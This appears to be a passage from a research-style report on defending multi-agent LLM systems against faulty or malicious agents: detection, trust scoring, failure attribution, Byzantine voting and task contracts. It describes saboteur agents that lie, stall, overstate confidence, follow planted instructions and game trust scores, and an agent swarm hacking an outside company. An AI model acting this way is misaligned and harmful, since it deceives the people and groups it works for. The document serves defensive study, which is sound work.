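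Two other real events from 2026 have limited relevance here. Microsoft Research mentions an early social network for agents that filled up with spam and scams soon after its launch, but its members had no joint task for one agent to ruin. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, recalls that a swarm of OpenAI's agents inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That hack harmed an outside company rather than the swarm's own work.

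Of these three events, only DeepMind's clearly shows one agent spoiling the joint work of others without anyone planning it, and it happened in a research run rather than in a product that people rely on. One case shows that this can happen, but not how often. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects real interactions between agents to increase soon, but says it is very uncertain what they will look like at scale. Some incidents may also go unnoticed. DeepMind's run would have looked like a complete success if nobody had checked how the agents solved the last 34 problems.

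## Can a faulty agent be detected and removed?

A group that catches errors before they spread can protect itself from a faulty agent without identifying it. Huang and colleagues tried two such defences on the systems they had made faulty.

Challenger is a passage in every agent's instructions that allows it to dispute what other agents send it. Many agents do only their assigned job, so a tester may keep testing a program even when it could have noticed that the plan was wrong. But the agents in most systems run on the same model, so each can partly do the others' jobs and has some chance of spotting their mistakes. Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it for errors and passes on a corrected version.

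The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved by Self-collaboration, in which the coder was the faulty agent.

| Defence | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

AutoTransform lowered the system's performance by 32.9 points, and the two defences together recovered 31.7 of them, or 96.4%. Under AutoInject they recovered 93% of the loss. These are very good results, but they come from an old model, GPT-3.5, and from programming, where a reviewer can find the error in the code. An inspector that reads a message such as "John's seminar is off this week" has nothing to check it against. The faulty coder also stays in the group and keeps making errors, so the defences have to catch each one.

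The inspector can be faulty too. Because it reads everything and can rewrite anything, it is the most useful agent for an attacker to compromise. Huang and colleagues' results all come from groups whose Inspector was not faulty. In the coding tool described earlier, a coordinator trusted a single verifier that had followed a planted instruction.

One option is to limit the inspector to commenting on messages without changing them, so that the receiver sees both the original and the objection. Running the inspector on a different model from the other agents should also make it less likely to miss the same errors they do. Challenger helps a little, because it lets the agents also dispute the Inspector's corrections.

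### Profiling and questioning

AgentXposed, by Xie and colleagues, tries to identify the saboteur by combining HEXACO, a six-trait model of human personality, with the Reid technique, a method of interrogating suspects. A language model first scores each agent from 1 to 10 on every trait, including honesty-humility, based on its role and early messages, then updates the scores as the conversation continues. If an agent's scores have moved by more than one point on average, AgentXposed starts asking questions, basing each on the previous answers and looking for contradictions. It then picks out the saboteur by how far the scores have moved. It doesn't need access to anyone's instructions, so a group with several principals could in principle use it.

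The researchers tested AgentXposed on conversations about MMLU questions, with one saboteur in every group. In the table, the first number in each cell is precision, the percentage of flagged agents that were saboteurs. The second is recall, the percentage of saboteurs that it flagged.

| Saboteur's strategy | Layered | Centralised | Decentralised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worse option | 84 / 78 | 81 / 75 | 82 / 74 |
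| Changed question | 79 / 70 | 77 / 69 | 78 / 66 |
| Invented fact | 79 / 68 | 77 / 66 | 78 / 68 |
| Delay | 78 / 64 | 75 / 60 | 76 / 56 |

Saboteurs that argued for a worse option were the easiest to detect, perhaps because they kept avoiding the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Delaying agents were the hardest, although they can be identified by their effect on cost instead. AgentXposed detected up to 95% of saboteurs that did not try to hide, such as those that confidently stated made-up facts.

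The method has two weaknesses that these figures don't measure. The baseline comes from the suspect's own early behaviour, so an agent that sabotages the work from its first message may not appear to change. The questioning could also make honest agents look guilty, because a model may drop a right answer when merely asked if it is sure, and will then seem inconsistent.

### One faulty agent in twenty

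The precision of around 80% comes from a test in which every group contained a saboteur. Most real groups presumably don't contain one, so a flagged agent is less likely to be guilty in practice than in that test.

Suppose one agent in twenty is faulty, and a detector catches 80% of faulty agents but also flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 agents, it flags 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 others. So 95 of the 135 flagged agents, about 70%, are non-faulty. If a group of twenty with one faulty agent removed every flagged member, it would lose about two non-faulty agents on average and would still keep the faulty one 20% of the time.

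A detector that caught every faulty agent would barely lower the share of flagged agents that are honest, which would still be 66%. Cutting the rate at which it wrongly flags honest agents from 10% to 1% would reduce that share to 19%. If a second test made mistakes independently of the first, only about 23% of the agents flagged by both would be honest. In practice, an honest agent that fails the first test because it writes oddly will probably fail the second for the same reason.

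The same arithmetic applies to AgentXposed. All its recall figures are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 saboteurs for each combination of strategy and structure. In its best result, it would have caught 62 of them and wrongly flagged 12 honest agents. If only one group in twenty had a saboteur, and it wrongly flagged honest agents in the other groups at the same rate, it would flag 240 honest agents for every 62 saboteurs, and its precision would fall from 84% to 21%.

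A flag is therefore a good reason to check an agent's claims, but a poor reason to expel it.

### Trusting some agents less

A group can also keep a doubtful agent and listen to it less. In the worked example of the opinion model, five honest agents with a stubbornness of 0.1 each gave the saboteur a fifth of their attention. If *w* is the saboteur's share of their attention, the same steps as before give their final belief as:

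x = (1 − g)w / (1 − (1 − g)(1 − w))

With *w* at 0.2, this is 0.64, and all five vote for the saboteur's option. With *w* at 0.1, it is 0.47, and they vote against that option. Lowering *w* doesn't make the honest agents less willing to listen to each other, as extra stubbornness would.

It is difficult to know which agents to trust less. Abedini and colleagues tested a defence in which the system's owner asks questions with known answers and scores each agent on the answers it gives before hearing from the others. The harness shows this trust score next to the agent's messages, and the other agents are told to follow the most trusted peers instead of the majority.

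The researchers compared several ways for the owner to set each agent's trust score. With a warm-up, the owner sets the scores from ten practice questions and doesn't change them afterward. The score is the agent's accuracy squared, so an agent that gets eight out of ten right has a score of 0.64. With random updates, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner adjusts the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. A combined version uses both the warm-up and the random updates.

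They also tested an adaptive saboteur, which answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts misleading the group. The table shows the percentage of honest agents that the saboteur talked out of a right answer.

| Language model | No trust scores | Random updates | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive saboteur | Combined, adaptive saboteur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 49 | 35 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
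| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 5 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 16 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

The scores helped against a saboteur that was wrong throughout, except on MiniMax-M2.5 with random updates. But the adaptive saboteur exploited the warm-up, because the honest agents now had instructions to follow it. On GPT-OSS-120B, its success rate was 95%, compared with 9% for a saboteur in a group without scores.

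Abedini and colleagues conclude that continuous updates eventually catch such an attacker. The combined version undid most of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse with it than with no trust scores. The updates are also based only on each agent's first answer. A saboteur could presumably give the right answer first, keep its score and then announce a change of mind, a tactic that worked well in Check Point's experiment.

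This defence needs an owner who can score everyone and questions whose answers the owner already knows, and the staff meeting has neither. Even a reliable score would show only that John's agent answers the test questions well, not that it is telling the truth about Tuesday. The researchers mention an attacker that targets a few particular decisions and behaves well on everything the owner tests.

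### Finding the responsible agent after a failure

After a group of agents fails, an investigator can work backwards through the log to find the cause, which researchers call failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual measures. Step accuracy is how often a method finds the exact step where the error occurred. Agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent, which is easier because an agent may act many times in one run.

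The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask it which agent caused the failure. Newer methods first work out which steps relied on which earlier ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table, another compared the rankings, and the group answered five instead of six. The table contained the missing film, so the error was in the comparison, not the retrieval.

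*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) adds a check on how each agent used what it received, which separates an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. Knowing which steps were connected gave mixed results on its own, but adding the check raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points.

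Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model together with its harness in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*. The table gives recent results on Who&When (184 failed runs with the decisive error marked), its larger successor Who&When Pro, and another benchmark, TraceElephant. The ranges cover three language models.

| Study | Failed runs | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
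| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 68.5–72.3 | 48.9–52.7 |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro (text) | 75.3–85.4 | 76.3–80.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | Five subsets of both, averaged | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Su and colleagues | Who&When, hand-crafted part | 68.4 | 29.3 |
| Su and colleagues | TraceElephant | 70.8 | 28.9 |

Even Deng and colleagues' method identifies the wrong agent in about three out of ten failures on Who&When. The simplest method did worse, identifying the right agent about 62% of the time and the right step at most 18% of the time. None of these results come from the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. Long logs make the task harder, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), because more steps separate the error from its consequences.

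Scores on Who&When Pro are probably higher partly because of how its creators built it. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they made each of the benchmark's 12,326 failures by inserting one error into a successful run, and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes it much more certain which error caused the failure, but a single error in an otherwise clean run may be easier to find than one of several natural mistakes. Guo and colleagues also found that leftover records revealed the inserted error in 636 of 811 runs by one system, and removed these records before testing.

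All these methods start from a complete log and a known failure. With several principals, each may hold only part of the log, and steering often produces a result that nobody recognises as a failure. The benchmarks also don't specifically test agents that try to hide what they did. Even a correct result identifies only the agent and its mistake, so it doesn't show whether John's agent is misconfigured or malicious.

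Qi and colleagues argue that most systems can't turn a diagnosis into a lasting improvement. But when Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a program that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the program's usual method.

### Accusation as a weapon

A faulty agent can also use any procedure that lets agents act on suspicion. Challenger, for instance, lets a saboteur dispute messages like any other agent. On Microsoft's platform, one planted warning turned dozens of agents against an innocent one. A saboteur might also persuade another agent to change its position and let a detector flag the change.

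The best defence is probably to treat an accusation like any other claim and ask for evidence that others can check. Anyone with the log can easily verify "The program said Braintree and you wrote Quincy", but "This agent is behaving suspiciously" is harder to verify.

Showing that an agent made a mistake doesn't prove that the mistake mattered. In the Who&When runs, Guo and colleagues' check flagged many decisions as possible new errors, but only 12% of the flagged decisions were the decisive error. In the Who&When Pro runs by one system, the figure was 60%. An accuser who searches a long log for an honest agent's mistakes will probably find some.

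### The cost of suspicion

Guarding against faulty agents also has drawbacks when every agent is honest. Just warning honest groups about saboteurs made them slower to agree in the number game. Huang and colleagues' fault-free groups solved two or three fewer problems with Challenger, a drop small enough that it could be chance. An inspector that has to approve every message delays each one.

But a group doesn't have to check everything. Guo and colleagues examined only 13–23% as many handovers of information as an exhaustive check would, and did at least as well on three sets of runs. Their method cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs. Checking afterwards doesn't slow the group down, but it comes too late to prevent a bad decision. A sensible compromise is to check before any step that is hard to undo, such as deleting one of Professor Alvarez's commitments, and to audit a sample of the rest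 later.

### Redirect, repair or remove?

Xie and colleagues compared two responses to a saboteur that argued for a worse option. They either removed it or redirected it by writing to it as if from the client and reminding it of its role and the task.

Removal worked better on knowledge and arithmetic questions, where it raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings. On the programming tasks, the team was less accurate with the saboteur removed than with it left in, across all three communication structures. Redirecting the saboteur raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that programming benefits from an extra team member, even an unreliable one.

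Redirection may work less well on newer models. Huang and colleagues noticed that faulty GPT-3.5 agents gradually forgot their instructions to make errors when other agents kept asking for corrections. GPT-4o agents followed those instructions more faithfully. A malicious principal can also repeat the instructions to make errors.

Removal is the wrong remedy for an agent that is only unavailable or misconfigured. If Sarah's agent works from an out-of-date calendar and the group expels it, the group loses its usual way of finding out when Sarah is free, and the next meeting may clash with her course. It would be better to keep the agent and ask Sarah to confirm any claim that would move the meeting. This also helps if the agent is compromised or incompetent, and Sarah only has to send one message. It fails if Sarah herself is lying, but replacing her agent would not help in that case either.

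Some agents are too dangerous to keep while somebody investigates. An agent that is passing a worm to other agents, for example, should be cut off at once, even if it later turns out not to be malicious. The group can let it back in after its operator has cleaned its memory, which may otherwise still contain the worm's instructions. If the agent was malicious, its principal can register another one under a new name unless somebody checks who is behind each account.

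## Can voting rules and protocols make a group withstand faulty agents?

A group can make decisions in a way that limits what a faulty agent can do, even if it can't identify that agent. Computer scientists worked out the basic conditions for this around 1980, for machines rather than language models.

### Three participants and one traitor

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that, without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to reach agreement despite f Byzantine ones. That means four participants to tolerate one and seven to tolerate two. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, engineers had assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty one.

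Lamport and colleagues give an informal argument for the smallest case, which carries over to the staff meeting. Suppose Professor Alvarez's agent picks a day and messages John's and Sarah's agents separately. Honest agents must all book the same day, and if Alvarez's agent is honest, it must be the day it picked. Sarah's agent receives "Tuesday" from Alvarez's agent and compares notes with John's agent, which claims to have received "Wednesday". There are two possible explanations:

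- John's agent is lying. Alvarez's agent sent "Tuesday" to both, so Sarah's agent has to book Tuesday.
- Alvarez's agent is lying. It sent "Tuesday" to one and "Wednesday" to the other, so Sarah's and John's agents have to find a common day.

Sarah's agent sees the same messages in both cases. Since the first explanation may be true, it has to book Tuesday. But if the second is true, John's agent is in the same position with the days reversed and has to book Wednesday, so the two agents book different days. More discussion doesn't help, because the liar can keep both explanations plausible. Pease and colleagues proved that even an unlimited number of rounds would not be enough.

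Adding a fourth participant, Mara's agent, solves the problem. Each assistant's agent tells the other two what it received from Alvarez's agent, then goes with the majority of its three reports. If John's agent lies, Sarah's and Mara's agents each have two true reports and one false one. If Alvarez's agent lies by naming three different days, all three assistants' agents end up with the same three reports and no majority, so they use a default they agreed on beforehand.

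Larger groups need more rounds of such reports, one more than the number of traitors. The last round alone can take 120 messages with seven participants and two traitors, and 3,024 with ten participants and three traitors, which is a lot if a language model has to write each one.

### What the bound assumes

The proof that 3f + 1 participants are enough assumes that every message arrives unchanged and that the receiver knows who sent it. It also assumes that participants can tell when a message is missing, which in practice requires a limit on delays and roughly synchronised clocks. Participants must also know the largest number of faulty participants to expect, and the honest ones must follow the algorithm exactly.

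Language-model agents often fail the last condition, which is probably why groups well within the limit still failed to agree in the experiments described earlier. An estimate of the number of faulty members that was right at the start may also soon be too low because, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a single compromised agent can spread malicious intent through a whole network.

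Signatures relax the bound. If nobody can forge them, John's agent can't invent a message from Alvarez's agent. If Alvarez's agent signs messages naming two different days, the assistants' agents can show each other the conflicting messages. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) explains that honest participants can then agree on what one member sent, however many of the others are faulty. Lamport's note gives a stricter figure of 2f + 1 with signatures, presumably because the honest members must still outvote the faulty ones in the group's decision.

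A group chat that shows everyone the same messages has much the same effect, because an agent can't tell Sarah one thing and John another. So for many groups of agents, the 3f + 1 bound isn't the main obstacle. But neither a signature nor a group chat stops an agent from lying about its own calendar.

Some designers assume that no agent is malicious. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's mistakes as non-malicious faults, so a majority vote among 2f + 1 agents is enough, because if at most f answers are wrong, at least f + 1 are right.

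However, agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three agents is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single agent. The number f has to cover all the agents that could be wrong at once, which may be every agent running on one model.

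### Ranking answers without a leader

In many protocols, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. If the leader is faulty, the group has to start again with a new leader. The voters may also accept a mediocre proposal when another member has a better answer.

The protocol in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses no leader. Several worker agents answer the question independently, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, each worth up to 20 points, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. When each score is a single number, this is the ordinary median. An evaluator that gives a good answer 0 instead of 90 lowers the average a lot but usually changes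 the median much less.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, this method got 71 right. Jo and Park compare that score with 64 for a protocol that needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs a majority. But they didn't run those two protocols. They assumed the leader's proposal would rank about a third of the way or halfway down the list of answers. The comparison therefore shows mainly that the answers the evaluators ranked first were better than the ones they ranked in the middle.

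The speed advantage also depends on Jo and Park's assumption that the faulty agents all lead first, which is the worst case for the protocols with leaders. In their simulations, those protocols took longer with each additional faulty agent, while the evaluators took about 221 seconds to agree, however many agents were faulty.

The researchers tested resistance to dishonest evaluators on a single question. Eight honest evaluators scored the answers, and they added dishonest ones that gave 100 points to a sabotaged answer and 0 to the honest workers' answers. The group still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators but chose the sabotaged one with seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. A robust median limits how far a minority can move a score, but it doesn't guarantee that the best answer ranks first.

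The printed scores suggest that the median made little difference here. A plain average would have chosen the same correct answer with up to five dishonest evaluators, one fewer than the median could withstand. This is because the sabotaged answer was easy to recognise. The researchers had inserted an advertisement and changed some numbers, and the honest evaluators gave it an average of 23 points, compared with 89 for the best answer.

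A plausible wrong answer would have been harder to keep from winning. One honest worker's wrong answer ranked fourth of ten, above two correct ones. If a single dishonest evaluator had given it 100 points and every other answer 0, it would have won under a plain average and under an ordinary median of the total scores. The geometric median might have prevented this, but checking that requires the separate scores for the five criteria, which the paper doesn't print.

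Jo and Park rely on a known property of the geometric median and support their design with these experiments, but they don't prove that their method as a whole withstands dishonest agents.

### Giving confident agents more weight

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) weights answers by confidence. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, so one confident agent can overrule six doubtful ones. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

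The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They asked the model for a number between 0 and 1, and they used a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer was right.

In each group tested, six of the seven agents were faulty. With the classifier, the group chose the right answer every time, on both mathematics and questions about which requests are safe to answer. When the models stated their own confidence, groups were right 90–100% of the time on mathematics but 20–40% of the time on the safety questions.

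Six faulty agents out of seven is far beyond the classical limit of two, but that limit is for agents that may do anything. These six were weaker models that answered as well as they could and didn't misreport their answers or confidence. In one of the mathematics tests, 70% of the group's initial answers were correct, so the six "faulty" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. Each task also had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly.

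A malicious agent can just claim to be certain. The classifier is harder to fool, but it needs access to every agent's internal activations, and separate principals are unlikely to give each other that access.

### Discarding extreme values

An older approach works on numbers. Suppose five agents are estimating how many minutes the staff meeting will need. One agent's own estimate is 12, and it hears 10, 11, 13 and 50 from the others. If it expects at most one faulty agent, it discards the furthest value on each side, 10 and 50, and averages the remaining 11, 12 and 13 to get 12. A plain average of all five would be 19.2. If the faulty agent had said 5,000 instead of 50, the plain average would have been over 1,000, but this rule would still have given 12.

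A faulty agent can keep its number from being discarded by choosing a less extreme one, such as 13. But any number that is kept lies between two honest ones, so the damage is small. The 3f + 1 bound also applies to this kind of approximate agreement, according to *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), and a group of five can tolerate one faulty agent.

The rule can also discard the truth. Perhaps only one agent has read the agenda, and the meeting really will take 50 minutes.

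Sentences have no highest and lowest values to discard, so Lee and colleagues had to change the rule for language models. In their version, each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers, then discards up to a fixed number of those that score lower than its own, starting with the worst. It reads the remaining answers and revises its own, and the group repeats this for several rounds. The method therefore discards only lower-scoring answers and doesn't average the rest. It also ignores how confident the senders claim to be.

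Lee and colleagues compared it with Zheng and colleagues' method in groups of seven, with dishonest agents that sent wrong answers and claimed to be completely certain. The table shows the accuracy of the stronger honest agents before and after six rounds in which every agent could message every other agent. In the first three rows, the group also had two weaker honest agents.

| Questions | Stronger honest agents | Dishonest agents | Weighted by stated confidence (%) | Scored by the receiver (%) |
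| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, level 4 | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81 → 50 | 81 → 78 |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 1 | 85 → 17 | 83 → 82 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78 → 0 | 74 → 67 |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100 → 10 | 100 → 93 |

A single dishonest agent sharply lowered the accuracy of the confidence-weighted groups, because the protocol made the honest agents adopt the most confident answer. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved every HMMT-25 problem, fell to 10% accuracy.

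Scoring by the receiver prevented most of this damage, although the stronger agents in these four tests still ended 1 to 7 points below where they started. In the last row, the four honest agents were right on every problem before they exchanged a message, so a majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. Six rounds of discussion reduced this to 93%. The method did better on another set of mathematics problems, where it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 42% to 55% and a stronger model's from 68% to 72%.

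The dishonest agents mainly overstated their confidence, which this method ignores. None of them tried to write arguments that would earn a high score from the receiver, as a saboteur trained to persuade might. The method also depends on agents that can recognise a good answer. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and remain wrong. The method also takes a lot of computation, since seven agents need 91 calls to a language model for six rounds on one question.

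### A harness for dealing with other agents

These methods assume that the question has a right answer. Chugh and colleagues propose a more general defence for agents with different principals, which they call a social harness. An agent's ordinary harness manages its dealings with its own principal, and the social harness would manage its dealings with everyone else. It has five layers:

- Identity: the harness signs every message, so the receiver can verify which agent sent it and for whom that agent acts. This is meant to prevent impersonation and Sybil identities.
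- Ordered group messaging: the harness offers operations for whole groups, such as collecting one reply from every member or sending all of them the same result.
- Personal firewalls: each agent's harness checks incoming messages before the agent acts on them.
- Shared norms and task contracts: the group fixes who may speak next and about what. For important tasks, it writes these rules as a formal protocol.
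- Institutions: each agent keeps a signed, tamper-evident record of its conversations. Others can investigate misconduct later and revoke the culprit's access.

The first two layers should make some failures impossible, the next two should let agents notice bad messages as they arrive, and the last deals with harm after it happens.

Delivering messages to every agent in the same order didn't stop agents from talking over each other in the group chat. The proposed messaging layer also has the group agree on the next speaker before any model starts writing. The rules must guarantee every agent a turn, or a malicious agent could keep the others from speaking.

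A firewall would first check a message's format. A separate copy of a language model, isolated from the agent's own work, would then check the message against the principal's policies and the sender's authority. If a student's agent reported that one of Professor Alvarez's commitments had been cancelled, the firewall could reject the claim without determining whether the agent was lying, because students have no authority over that commitment.

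### A contract for the staff meeting

A task contract could settle the two questions that the stalling assistant's agent exploited, namely what quorum is enough and who may postpone. For a group with five assistants, the contract might look like this:

1. By Monday at 17:00, each assistant's agent sends a list of every half-hour its principal can make this week. A missing list counts as an empty one.
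2. Alvarez's agent books the half-hour that suits the most assistants, provided it suits at least four of the five.
3. Only the professor may postpone the meeting. The booking stands until the professor does so.
4. Once the meeting is in the calendars, the agents stop discussing it.

Suppose John's agent is the staller, and the other four assistants are all free on Wednesday at 10:00. If John's agent sends an empty list, or none at all, Alvarez's agent books Wednesday anyway. If John's agent then reports a new conflict, Alvarez's agent ignores it under the fourth rule. If John's agent asks to move the meeting to next week, the request goes to the professor, and the meeting stays on Wednesday in the meantime.

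The quorum must be low enough for the group to reach it without the number of stallers it expects. With five assistants, a quorum of four withstands one staller but not two. The contract also needs a rule for weeks when no time suits four people, such as letting the professor choose. Under the contract, the group proceeds without an assistant who really is busy, just as it would without a staller, so John may miss a meeting he wanted to attend.

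It also leaves John's agent some room to steer the outcome, though the agent can no longer block the meeting. Suppose Tuesday and Wednesday both suit the other four people, and John is free on both days but prefers Wednesday. If his agent lists only Wednesday, that day appears to suit five people and Tuesday only four, so Wednesday wins.

How well the contract works depends on what carries it out. If it's just another paragraph in the instructions, Alvarez's agent might still cancel the meeting after reading a persuasive excuse. An ordinary program in the harness could instead compare the lists and make the booking. The language models would then only have to work out when their principals are free, and excuses could not affect the program's count.

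Chugh and colleagues have not built the five layers or tested them together, so nobody knows how well they would work. Their group chat comes closest to testing one layer, and it helped some groups but made others less successful. They also don't say who would write the contracts or what happens when a contract doesn't cover a situation. Taking turns would slow the group down, as would every firewall check.

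### What the rules can't settle

A voting rule only works on answers that can be compared. Numbers can be averaged, but the result may not be usable. If two agents propose meeting on Tuesday at 9:00 and Thursday at 9:00, the average is Wednesday at 9:00, when perhaps nobody is free. For free text, another language model usually has to judge which messages are better or mean the same thing, so the group depends on that model as well as on the voting rule.

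Judging is harder still when principals want different things. Jo and Park's evaluators looked for factual and logical errors, which every principal wants to avoid. If the assistants' agents scored meeting times instead, each would have a reason to give its own principal's favourite 100 points and the others 0. The dishonest evaluators scored this way too, but here every agent would do so to serve its principal. Robust voting methods work by limiting the influence of a minority, so they don't help when everyone votes this way.

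Finally, a false statement can satisfy every rule. John's agent can falsely report that he is busy on Tuesday in a message that has a valid signature, arrives on time, reaches everyone and follows the contract. Lamport and colleagues recognised that their algorithm has a similar limit. It ensures that every processor uses the same reading from a sensor, but it can't make a faulty sensor's reading correct. For important readings, they recommend several sensors, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. A contract could similarly require a second source before anyone moves an existing commitment, but the only other source for John's personal appointments may be John.
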